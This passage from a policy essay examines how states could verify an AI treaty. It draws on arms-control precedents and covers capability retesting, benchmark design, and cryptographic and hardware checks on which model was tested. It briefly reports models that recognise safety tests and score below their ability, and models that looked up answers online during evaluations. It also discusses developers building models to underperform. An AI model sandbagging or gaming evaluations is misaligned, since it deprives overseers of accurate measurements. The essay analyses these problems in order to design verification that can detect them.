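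If the treaty used a capability threshold, B would send test results, along with the prompts, tools and extra training used to produce them. A could check whether B had chosen sensible tests, but could not repeat them without the model. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that a technical finding can support a judgement on compliance only if it comes from an accepted method with a known margin of error. Scores on tests of dangerous skills do not yet meet that condition, though a count of operations can.

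If the states disagree about the treaty's wording, such as whether post-training counts, B needs to send A its legal reasoning and the separate totals. A can assess the argument in full, though it may still disagree.

Even an honest B has reason to keep its answer short, because token counts and utilisation figures are trade secrets. Under the draft, the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, so each government would see training logs from the other country's companies. B might agree to show the log to a few approved experts but not to hand over a copy, in which case A would have to trust the experts' summary.

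### The 9M729 missile

The United States and Russia argued for about six years over whether one missile exceeded a range limit. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly in its standard design mode until its fuel ran out. Like an AI model's performance on a test, this range was a capability, and nobody could determine it by looking at the missile.

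In 2013 the United States told Russia that it suspected a violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and in 2014 it made its suspicions public. Either side could take a complaint to a joint commission, but the treaty set no deadline for an answer, and its inspections had ended in 2001. Russia denied any violation, said it did not know which missile the Americans meant, and accused the United States of its own breaches, including one involving missile-defence launchers in Romania. American officials insisted that they had told Russia which companies were involved and where the tests took place. Late in 2017 they publicly named the missile by its Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged the missile but maintained that it was legal.

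In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, accused Russia of first testing the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles that would not be based on land. He said Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each series of tests looked legal by itself, and together they showed a violation only if both used the same missile. A would face a similar problem if B produced good test results for one model while B's company used another.

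On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry invited foreign military attachés to a static display near Moscow, where it showed a launcher and the missile's canister and gave the maximum range as 480 kilometres. The United States and its main allies stayed away. American officials said, correctly, that a display could not establish how far the missile flew, because range depends on the engine, the fuel and the weight, none of which a visitor can measure by looking at a canister. Similarly, A's experts could not determine the number of training tokens from a file of a model's weights.

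The United States demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, and Russia refused. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. By then, according to American intelligence, Russia had deployed several battalions equipped with the missile. Russia promised not to be the first to deploy missiles of the banned ranges, but this meant little to governments that believed it had already deployed them. It dropped the promise in 2025.

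### The Navalny questions

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020. After he was transferred to Berlin, German, French and Swedish laboratories found that he had been poisoned with a Novichok-type nerve agent. Russia invoked Article IX first. In September it demanded that Germany hand over its analyses and samples within 10 days (Interfax, *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*). Germany replied in time, but Russia called the reply unsatisfactory.

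On 5 October 2021, 45 states sent Russia four questions under paragraph 2 about what it had done to investigate the use of a chemical weapon on its territory. Russia replied two days later with 231 pages of enclosures. Meier and Kelle (2021) found that these included old diplomatic correspondence, news articles, and parliamentary questions from a far-right German party. In the covering note, *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (Russian Federation, 2021), Russia put questions to Germany, France and Sweden and gave them 10 days to answer.

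Germany, France, Sweden and Britain replied on 18 October. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021) reports Germany's position that it had already provided "fully sufficient information" and that Russia had all it needed to investigate. In a second *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), Russia conceded that the replies had arrived on time but dismissed them as "bereft of substance". When Britain wrote again in November, Russia responded in its *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Ninth Session* (2021), quoting Article IX's duty to give sufficient information and accusing the other side of breaking it.

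The UK government (2021) objected that Russia had made no attempt to answer the four questions, and that Russian doctors had treated Navalny first and could have taken their own samples. This objection is strong, but Russia had a complaint about withheld evidence. It said that the OPCW had left the chemical's formula out of its report at Germany's insistence, and that it could not establish a crime without such evidence. A would give B grounds for the same complaint if it accused B of an illegal run and then refused to show the log on which it based the accusation.

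The European Union (2022) was still asking for substantive answers the following year. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the cause was epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs. This time they submitted their request through the council, on 5 March 2026, and the chairperson forwarded it the same day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) shows that Russia replied on 13 March, two days before the deadline.

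The second exchange also raised a legal dispute. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that Russia's representative argued that toxins belong exclusively under the Biological Weapons Convention. The British ambassador, Rampling, said in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that the director-general had confirmed that the Chemical Weapons Convention covers epibatidine. The council kept the matter open at the end of its March session. France wrote again on 4 May, 60 days after the request.

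In July the Russian envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the council that Russia gave all its clarifications on time and in the same style as the questions. He also complained that the other delegations wanted a confession and offered no facts (RIA Novosti, *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать*, 2026). Russia answered the original questions in two days in 2021 and in eight days in 2026, so a five-day limit would have brought the 2026 answer three days sooner but given the other side no more information. Article IX requires a sufficient answer but lets each government judge whether it has received one.

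### Asking first or inspecting first

*Putting chemical weapons questions to Russia backfired*, a 2021 opinion article in The Hill, called the 45 states' questions weak and predicted that they would not hold Moscow accountable. The questions did not do so, but they required little of the states that asked them, and 55 states, still well under a third of the OPCW's members, supported a critical statement there that autumn.

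The clarification procedure works better on governments that have made a mistake. Trapp, who spent 13 years at the OPCW's secretariat, reports that almost a third of the members' initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999. Some governments had not realised what they had to declare, and others lacked the laws or the staff. Even the United States was late in declaring its chemical industry. The OPCW avoided the word "non-compliance" and offered help, and its staff visited some capitals to collect the declarations. Trapp considers this approach successful for administrative failings, though slow and expensive. Disputes about actual weapons were much more divisive.

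There would probably be similar confusion early in an AI treaty. A company might leave post-training out of its compute total, or a ministry might not know that a university had rented enough chips to cross the reporting threshold. A private letter would let B file a late declaration without defending itself in public.

If B is hiding a model, A's letter alerts B to A's suspicions. The company can then delete logs, move chips and tell its engineers what to say. A detailed lie from B may still help A, because A's intelligence services can try to disprove a specific claim, such as a date or a number of tokens. But that may take months, and B can use the model in the meantime. Russia had years to deploy the 9M729 missile because the INF Treaty gave the United States no way to request an inspection when Russia's answers didn't resolve the dispute.

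Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the draft AI agreement obliges A to ask B for clarification before requesting an inspection. If A's case rests on chip sales and a large building, which B can't easily get rid of, A loses little by writing to B first. If the case depends on a log that one administrator could erase, A would do better to request the inspection at once and leave its questions to the inspectors.

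## Testing the model a second time

B may answer A's letter by admitting that the model exists and sending test scores that put it below a capability threshold. If A doubts the scores, further letters won't help, but a team that didn't produce the scores can test the model again (second-opinion testing).

The testers need access to the model, through either its weights or a server that runs it, and some assurance that B has given them the right one. They can then measure how well it performs on a given set of tasks and under given conditions. They can't find a model that B has hidden, and they learn little about how much compute was used to train the one they test.

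No treaty body retests models yet, but the US government regularly tests Chinese ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, can test a model without B's permission when the developer has published the weights. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closest to a treaty dispute, because DeepSeek had published its own results and CAISI reached a different conclusion.

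### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April, CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It published the results on 1 May. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning that their tasks were not public, so DeepSeek should not have been able to train on them. CAISI had committed to the whole suite in advance, so it could not pick only the tests on which V4 Pro did badly. It ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check that its setup worked, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

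CAISI then combined the results into one number with item response theory, a method from human examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It reports ability on a scale where a 200-point lead multiplies the odds of solving any given task by about three, and a 400-point lead by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 200 points higher will solve it about 76% of the time.

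CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 ± 28, near GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old and which CAISI scored at 999 ± 27.

Suppose a treaty covers every model that scores above 900. V4 Pro scores 800 on CAISI's suite, which puts it outside the treaty, but its results on DeepSeek's suite imply a score of 999, which would put it inside. The ± figures are 95% intervals for sampling error. The two scores differ by 199 points, with a margin of about √(28² + 27²) = 39, so chance can't explain the difference. DeepSeek didn't report a score on CAISI's scale, so the 999 is inferred, but an error of a few dozen points in it would not change the conclusion.

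A developer that normally wants a high score would want a low one under a treaty, to keep its model from being covered. Each government would then have to rely on the other side's evaluation. China would cite the US government's finding that V4 Pro was eight months behind, and the US would have to defend DeepSeek's technical report.

### The choice of tasks

CAISI's results for the two models show where the 199 points come from:

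| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 46% | 63% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% |
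| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% |

V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 or within about a point of it on science and mathematics. It was far behind on three benchmarks: the hacking challenges, PortBench (rewriting a program in another language), and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that these three explain the huge difference in the overall score. They add that CAISI tested V4 Pro on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated its results on the rest.

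The result also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each among the nine, so each of those counts for a fifth of the total, while a mathematics benchmark counts for a fifteenth. The three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst against Opus 4.6 therefore carry half the weight. If CAISI had used only its science and mathematics tests, it would have rated V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 from the same runs.

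The same was true of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. When CAISI tested it in November 2025, it scored 93% on one mathematics benchmark, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

An overall average is probably the wrong measure for a treaty threshold, because governments worry about particular abilities, and a model can be strong in one and ordinary in another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fitted one scale for overall ability and a separate one for hacking. It found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model from December 2025, and similar in hacking to one from February 2026. Setting a threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid arguments about how much weight to give mathematics, but it would also give a model several chances to exceed a threshold by luck.

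The negotiators also have to decide whether the tasks should be public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the makers of the WeirdML benchmark, compares models with published weights against the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were behind by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The analysis suggests that developers let public test questions into the training data, train for the tests, or do both.

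Under a treaty, B's company would not deliberately train its model on the test answers, since it wants a low score. But it might do so by accident, or for customers who compare benchmark scores, and the treaty could then cover a model that had only memorised the answers. B therefore has its own reason to want held-out tasks, which the developer has not seen. A wants them because a developer that knows the tasks can prepare its model to raise or lower the score.

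Neither government will trust a set of held-out tasks that only the other has seen. Even ARC-AGI-2 is only semi-private. *How far behind are open models?* notes that closed models receive its puzzles through their developers' own servers, while open models run elsewhere, so any leak would favour the closed models, which in CAISI's comparison were the American ones. Each government could contribute half of a large pool of tasks, and the treaty's technical secretariat could draw from it at random. Each side could first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its half, which would reveal nothing about the tasks but would show later whether anyone had changed them.

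### How hard the testers try

CAISI gave every model the same simple software agent, a program that lets the model run commands in a loop until it finishes or uses up its budget. Brand and Lambert object that developers train their models to work inside more elaborate programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and that a fair comparison would use the program and prompts best suited to each model. They think benchmark results from simple set-ups suggest that models can't yet port an application to another programming language. But Bun, a real programming tool, moved from one language to another in a change of about a million lines.

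Brand wrote most of that criticism, and the two authors disagree about how much it matters. Lambert agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand believes. The objection matters more for a treaty than for a ranking. If testing with a simple agent lowers every model's score by 100 points, the ranking stays the same, but a model whose best score is 950 would score 850 and fall below a treaty threshold of 900.

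Very small changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's score. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, recommends a prompt that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The prompt contains no mathematics, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics benchmarks without it. On a single task, a fall from a 95% chance of success to 90% roughly halves the odds, which is equivalent to about 130 points on CAISI's scale. Z.ai published its prompt because it wanted people to see the model at its best. A company in B's position would have no reason to publish one, so testers could treat the developer's recommended settings only as a starting point.

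The same applies to reproducing the developer's scores. This was a good check in the V4 Pro evaluation because DeepSeek had an incentive to report a high score. But if B reports a low score and the testers get the same one, they may have repeated B's weak set-up. Matching DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, also did not show whether CAISI's agent suited V4 Pro on the long software and hacking tasks, where most of the gap lay.

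Then there is the budget. CAISI limits how much text a model can read and write on each task, measured in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

CAISI allowed a million tokens per task on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, and it lists the token budget as one likely reason, along with the prompt and the agent. If a treaty doesn't set a budget, A can always argue that the model would have succeeded with more tokens. But a fixed token budget becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, so the annex could instead fix a sum of money per task and let the number of tokens grow.

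Scoring rules cause smaller differences. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI averages the results over all tasks, while the benchmark's organisers combine them differently. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's scores for the same models were 63% and 79%.

Some errors instead raise a model's score. In an earlier set of hacking tests, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by looking up the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had done so. Testers need to read the record of each success as well as count the successes, and B would insist on it. Hosting can also cause errors, since companies that rent out access to open models sometimes run them with subtle faults. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that CAISI's type of scoring can identify a model that fails easy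 tasks and passes much harder ones. That pattern may mean something is wrong with the run, even if the total score looks ordinary.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models are increasingly able to recognise a safety test. A model may therefore score below its ability.

### Who does the testing

When CAISI published its evaluation of three earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates". The announcement also listed maintaining American leadership in AI among the tasks of CAISI's parent agency. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI describes its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them. But no Chinese government would accept its score as final, and under a treaty both CAISI's and DeepSeek's interests would reverse. According to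 Trapp, the chemical weapons inspectors' findings are credible partly because the staff neither seek nor receive instructions from any government.

Governments can also delay publishing test results. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the Commerce Department's leaders then could not decide what to do and the results stayed unpublished for months. A treaty would need deadlines for both testing and publishing the results.

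Joint testing reduces both problems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* with CAISI on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way K3 was hosted meant the two institutes could run only some of their tests. They based K3's overall hacking score on one benchmark, ExploitBench, so they gave it a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The Just Security article recommends that close partners make such assessments routine, partly because Beijing would find the results harder to dismiss as protectionism. Ten governments already share testing methods through an international network.

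The institutes published one common set of results for K3, which does not show how far apart two separate teams' results would have been. Their figures for GLM-5.2 suggest how much results can vary. CAISI's assessment of 8 July gives that model 21.4 ± 0.9% on ExploitBench, and the joint assessment two weeks later gives it 24%, without explaining the difference. The difference is small but nearly three times the stated error, even though the benchmark was the same and CAISI took part in both assessments.

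Results differ much more when teams use different benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, half the gap that CAISI measured for V4 Pro.

Luck adds to the disagreement when a test is expensive to repeat. The institutes let K3 attack a simulated company network ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and it completed the 32-step attack once. If its true success rate is 10%, a second team making ten attempts has about a one in three chance (0.9^10 = 0.35) of seeing no success. A treaty rule that covered any model able to complete the attack would then depend on which team had run the test. A rule based on the average number of steps completed would give steadier results. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5.

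### Designated laboratories

The OPCW has dealt with many of these problems in chemistry. Its inspectors send samples that need outside analysis to member states' laboratories that have passed the OPCW's examinations. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) lists 30 of them in 25 countries, including two each in China, Russia and the United States and one in Iran.

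To get on the OPCW's list, a laboratory needs accreditation from a recognised body and must score three As, or two As and a B, in three consecutive proficiency tests. To stay on it, the laboratory must normally take a test at least once a year. If it fails, the OPCW suspends or removes it and sends it no more real samples. A Polish laboratory got an F in 2021 and had regained its place by 2024. Porton Down in Britain and Lawrence Livermore in the United States, among the best-known weapons laboratories in the world, each got a B in 2023.

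In a proficiency test, the organisers add chemicals to a sample and see which ones each laboratory finds. OPCW (2023) reports that in one round, 14 laboratories found all seven chemicals and five found six, so even specialists miss chemicals in a sample known to contain some. This is a good reason for the OPCW's practice of using at least two laboratories in a real case. OPCW inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five for outside analysis.

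Each laboratory in a real case receives three unmarked containers, which hold the real sample, a control sample and a blank, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*. A laboratory that finds nerve agent in the blank has contaminated its equipment, and one that misses the chemical in the control can't be trusted about the real sample. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says that the examinations also cover chain of custody, the record of who held the sample at every moment. The OPCW does not reveal which laboratories worked on which case.

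This secrecy caused trouble in 2018, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, England. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reports that the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, cited confidential information from a Swiss laboratory to claim that the samples contained BZ, an agent he linked to NATO arsenals. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), Ahmet Üzümcü replied that the OPCW's own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ in the control sample. Two laboratories had correctly reported it. He also confirmed that the OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports because the reports would reveal who did the analysis. Governments that doubted him therefore could not check his account. The OPCW could have avoided this by depositing a sealed list of each container's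 contents with several governments beforehand and opening it when the argument began.

An AI treaty could copy most of this system. The secretariat could send each candidate institute a model whose best score it already knows, withhold the developer's prompt and tools, and see how close the institute gets to that score. In a real dispute, the testers could run two reference models alongside B's, one known to be above the threshold and one below. If they found the stronger one to be below the threshold, they would have to start again. Testing doesn't use up a copy of the weights as it does a chemical sample, so any number of institutes could test the model, although B would want very few to have a copy.

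The comparison fails in one respect. The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* says that the laboratories' work is mainly qualitative, since they report which chemicals are present. Whether a chemical is present doesn't depend on the instrument the laboratory uses. A capability score is a quantity that can't be determined until someone has chosen the tasks, the agent and the budget. Without a prior treaty on methods, good AI institutes would probably not agree on whether V4 Pro is above 900, even though good laboratories can agree on whether a sample contains sarin.

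### Perplexity as a yardstick

States would have much less to argue about if they used a metric that needed no agent, prompt or scoring rule. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To measure it, the tester feeds the model a passage and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

perplexity = e^(−(1/n) × Σ ln p)

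If the model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity over a few million tokens leaves almost no sampling error, and two teams with the same weights and the same text should get almost the same result.

The states still have to agree on the text used for the test. It must be text that no model has trained on, which rules out most public text, and the result depends on whether it consists of novels or computer code. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the treaty would have to count per character rather than per token.

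Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and it can make the model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to do more of this training.

B's company could stop basic training just short of the limit and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning. Since B wants the model to look weak, the company could also give it a little extra training that made it much worse at predicting ordinary text but left most of its useful skills intact. A low perplexity would therefore be good evidence that a model is strong, because nobody can fake good predictions of text that nobody has seen, but a high perplexity would show very little. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, so it could serve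 as a first check to send some models straight to full testing, but it should never be used to clear a model.

### A band around the threshold

When a model's perplexity looks harmless or the parties dispute its scores, the treaty needs a rule for deciding from several imperfect scores whether the model is covered. Before any state is accused, the parties would agree on the test suite's domains, weights, scoring and budget, and on a sealed pool of tasks.

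The tasks should be ones that a model at the threshold would solve about half the time. In CAISI's model, a task contributes information in proportion to p × (1 − p), so one task that a model solves half the time gives more information than six that it solves 96% of the time. By the same formula, a margin of ±28 requires about 600 tasks of the right difficulty, and ±14 requires about 2,400. The mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's suite could do little to separate the two models because both scored above 90% on them.

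At least two institutes that had passed the proficiency tests would then test the model. The OPCW's director-general picks laboratories alone and in secret, but the choice could not be secret here because B would know who was testing its model. The secretariat could instead propose five institutes and let A and B each strike one. A should be allowed to submit prompts and tools for the testers to try, because B has no reason to supply good ones. B should be allowed to see the record of every success and challenge any that came from a leaked or looked-up answer.

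The average of the testers' scores will still be uncertain. If s is the sampling error from the tasks, t the typical scatter between competent testers and n the number of testers, the half-width of a 95% band is roughly

w = 1.96 × √(s² + t²/n)

CAISI's ±28 corresponds to an s of 14. Nobody has measured t, but the proficiency tests would provide a way to do so. If t were 40 points, two testers would give a band of 62 points on either side of their average. With a threshold of 900, the treaty would cover a model that averaged above 962 and exclude one that averaged below 838. A model in between would be tested further, with more tasks, a larger budget and two more institutes. Four testers would narrow the band to 48 points on either side, but doubling the tasks with only two testers would hardly change it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the testers.

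A might prefer to use the highest score instead of the average because weak elicitation can only lower a result. That argument has some merit, but luck and leaked answers can raise results. With these figures, the higher of two scores would exceed the average by more than 20 points even if neither tester had made a mistake. If the treaty uses the highest score, its threshold should be higher by that amount.

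The band would not have settled the V4 Pro dispute. CAISI's 800 lies below it and the 999 implied by DeepSeek's results lies above it, so each side would have claimed a clear result. A band allows for luck and for differences between testers, but not for differences between test suites, which measure different things. If the parties can agree on a suite, few models should fall inside the band, since the best American score on CAISI's scale rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But some developers will aim for just under the threshold, and the treaty has to specify what happens to a model that is still in the band after four institutes have tested it.

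## Proving which model was tested without giving it away

CAISI could be sure that it was testing DeepSeek V4 Pro because DeepSeek had published the weights. With a secret model, the testers have only the file that B gives them, or a server in B that answers their questions. B could offer last year's model, a smaller one from the same family, or a copy saved halfway through training. It could also offer the right model with a little extra training to make it fail at hacking.

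B won't let A take the weights home to examine for as long as it likes, because that would give a rival a working copy of the model. A also has to keep its held-out test questions secret from B.

Commercial customers face a milder form of the substitution problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines companies that sell access to one language model and secretly run a different one. Customers see only the answers, and a dishonest seller can recognise questions from well-known tests and send those to the genuine model. B would instead send the testers' questions to a weak model.

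Auditors can catch many substitutions by comparing answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that compares a suspect server's answers with a stored statistical profile of the claimed model's answers. Across 16 models, the test distinguished the claimed model from a substitute in all 240 combinations, including pairs from the same developer. But the auditor must first have a profile of the genuine model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also assumes that the auditor can question a trusted copy, and A has no trusted copy of a model that B has kept secret.

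### A fingerprint of the weights

B can prove that a file hasn't changed with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the weights. On the day training ends, B's company puts the weights and a secret random number through a public formula, which returns perhaps 64 characters, and deposits this string with the treaty's technical secretariat. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define the two properties that make the string useful. It is "hiding", meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights, and "binding", meaning that nobody can feasibly find different weights that produce the same string.

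On the day of the test, the testers' computer recalculates the string from the file it has received. If the strings match, the file has not changed since the deposit. B should make the deposit before anyone draws the test questions, because Luck and colleagues found that a developer who knows the questions can build a model that passes an audit and behaves quite differently afterwards.

The formulas are mature, and ordinary internet security depends on them. But A still has to trust that B calculated the fingerprint from the right weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) both present ways to check a model's computations, but both assume that the initial fingerprint is correct. If B deposits the fingerprint of a decoy, the decoy will pass every later check.

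Fingerprints also stop matching after harmless changes, because altering a single weight produces a completely different string. Scher and Thiergart point out that developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release. They suggest keeping a secure log of every version, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Nobody has yet made such a log secure enough to use against a state that controls the computers.

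### Re-running part of the training

A deposited fingerprint doesn't reveal how the company produced the weights. For that, the company has to keep records during training that somebody else can check. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a system for verifying scientists' training runs, which works as follows:

1. The company saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and calculates a fingerprint of each copy.
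2. It combines these fingerprints into one string and publishes the string in a ledger.
3. A random draw, which nobody could have predicted before that, selects a few intervals.
4. The verifier loads the weights from the start of a selected interval, repeats the training steps on the same data, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

Rerunning an interval that the company reported honestly gives almost the same result, with small differences because chips may add numbers in a different order each time. The result will be clearly different if the company invented the interval or used other data.

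When a fraction f of the intervals is false and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10% of the intervals are false, a verifier who repeats 30 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one false interval. With 1% false, the verifier needs about 300 repeats for a 95% chance. If the company divided a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 intervals, repeating 30 of them would take 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or almost four weeks on a thousand H100s.

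Shorter intervals reduce the computation needed for each repeat but require more saved copies. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, so 10,000 copies fill 8 petabytes. *SciCheck* limits storage by deleting the copies that nobody selected after each pass through the training data. Language-model developers often make only about one pass, so they would have to hold the draws more than once per pass.

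Re-running would also show whether a training log belongs to the model in question. If the repeated intervals match the log and the last one ends with the fingerprinted weights, A has good evidence that the logged run produced this model, and can calculate the compute from the log.

Other versions need less computation. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) calculates a compressed fingerprint at every training step and replays only occasional steps. This slowed training by at most 19% and raised memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2 billion parameters, but the 400-billion-parameter model would be 200 times larger. The fast version also relies on a disguised program inside the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate or alter it. That may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but B's intelligence services would probably try to do so.

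Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that partial re-running would be ready in one to five years. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed proof of training among the methods that need research and lack working prototypes. Both systems described above came out after that assessment, but they are meant to check scientific claims. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might learn to fake records of training it never did, and list detecting such fakes as an open problem.

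Even a true record can mislead A, because the company might copy the final weights to another site and continue training there, or keep careful records of a small run and none of a large one.

### Testing inside a sealed computer

Verifiers who re-run training need the company's weights, code and data, and testers need at least the weights. A sealed computer would let them use this material without seeing it. Chipmakers sell a version under the name Confidential Computing. As Baker and colleagues explain it, both sides first read and approve a test program. B then supplies the encrypted weights and the testers supply encrypted questions, which the chip lets only that program read. The program releases only the agreed result, which might be one score or a pass or fail. The chip digitally signs the result to confirm which program produced it. The program can also check the fingerprint of the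 weights before the test starts.

Lawfare has proposed this kind of private computation for checking a US-Chinese AI treaty, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. It is harder to use with frontier models. The 800 gigabytes in the example are ten times the memory of an H100, and Ansari reports that current versions don't work across several AI chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a researchers' meeting in May, also describes Confidential Computing as generally impractical for the largest models.

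Both governments would have to trust the company that designed the chip and whoever manages its secret keys. With an Nvidia chip, B might suspect that American intelligence had a backdoor, and with a Huawei chip, A would have the same worry about China. The industry's security record won't reassure either of them. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported for 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this type. They also cite the case of a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop. If the computer is in B's territory, B can also attack the hardware physically, which present designs do little to prevent.

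Sealing the computer also makes good elicitation harder. Testers can run only the program that both sides approved, so they can't try a prompt they think of later. Scher and Thiergart note that effective tests may require extra training of the model or a look at its internal workings, and each new kind of access needs another round of approval. B would want to read the record of every success to check for leaked answers, but that would expose the questions. The testers could release the record afterwards and never use those questions again, if they had plenty more.

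Cryptographers can also avoid special chips by using a zero-knowledge proof, in which B shows that a statement is true, for example that a certain answer came from the fingerprinted weights, without revealing anything else. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a simpler, related method. B commits to every intermediate number in the model's calculation, and the verifier picks a random path from the answer back to the input. At each point on the path, B discloses the number there, the numbers that feed directly into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier checks that they are consistent.

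Dong, writing for Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that something happened without giving away a model's weights. This is true, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, producing full proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. Researchers have narrowed the gap greatly in the past two years, and proofs that keep pace with a frontier model now look plausible within several years. Until then, a hacking test that allows a million tokens per task is a poor candidate for a full proof.

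### A neutral site

If neither government trusts the other's chips, they can rely on physical security instead. In the "trusted clusters" that Baker and colleagues propose, A's side supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it knows that the test is not rigged. B's side controls the room around them, so that once the weights are inside, only the agreed result can come out. It blocks radio signals with a metal enclosure, monitors every cable, and searches the operators as they leave.

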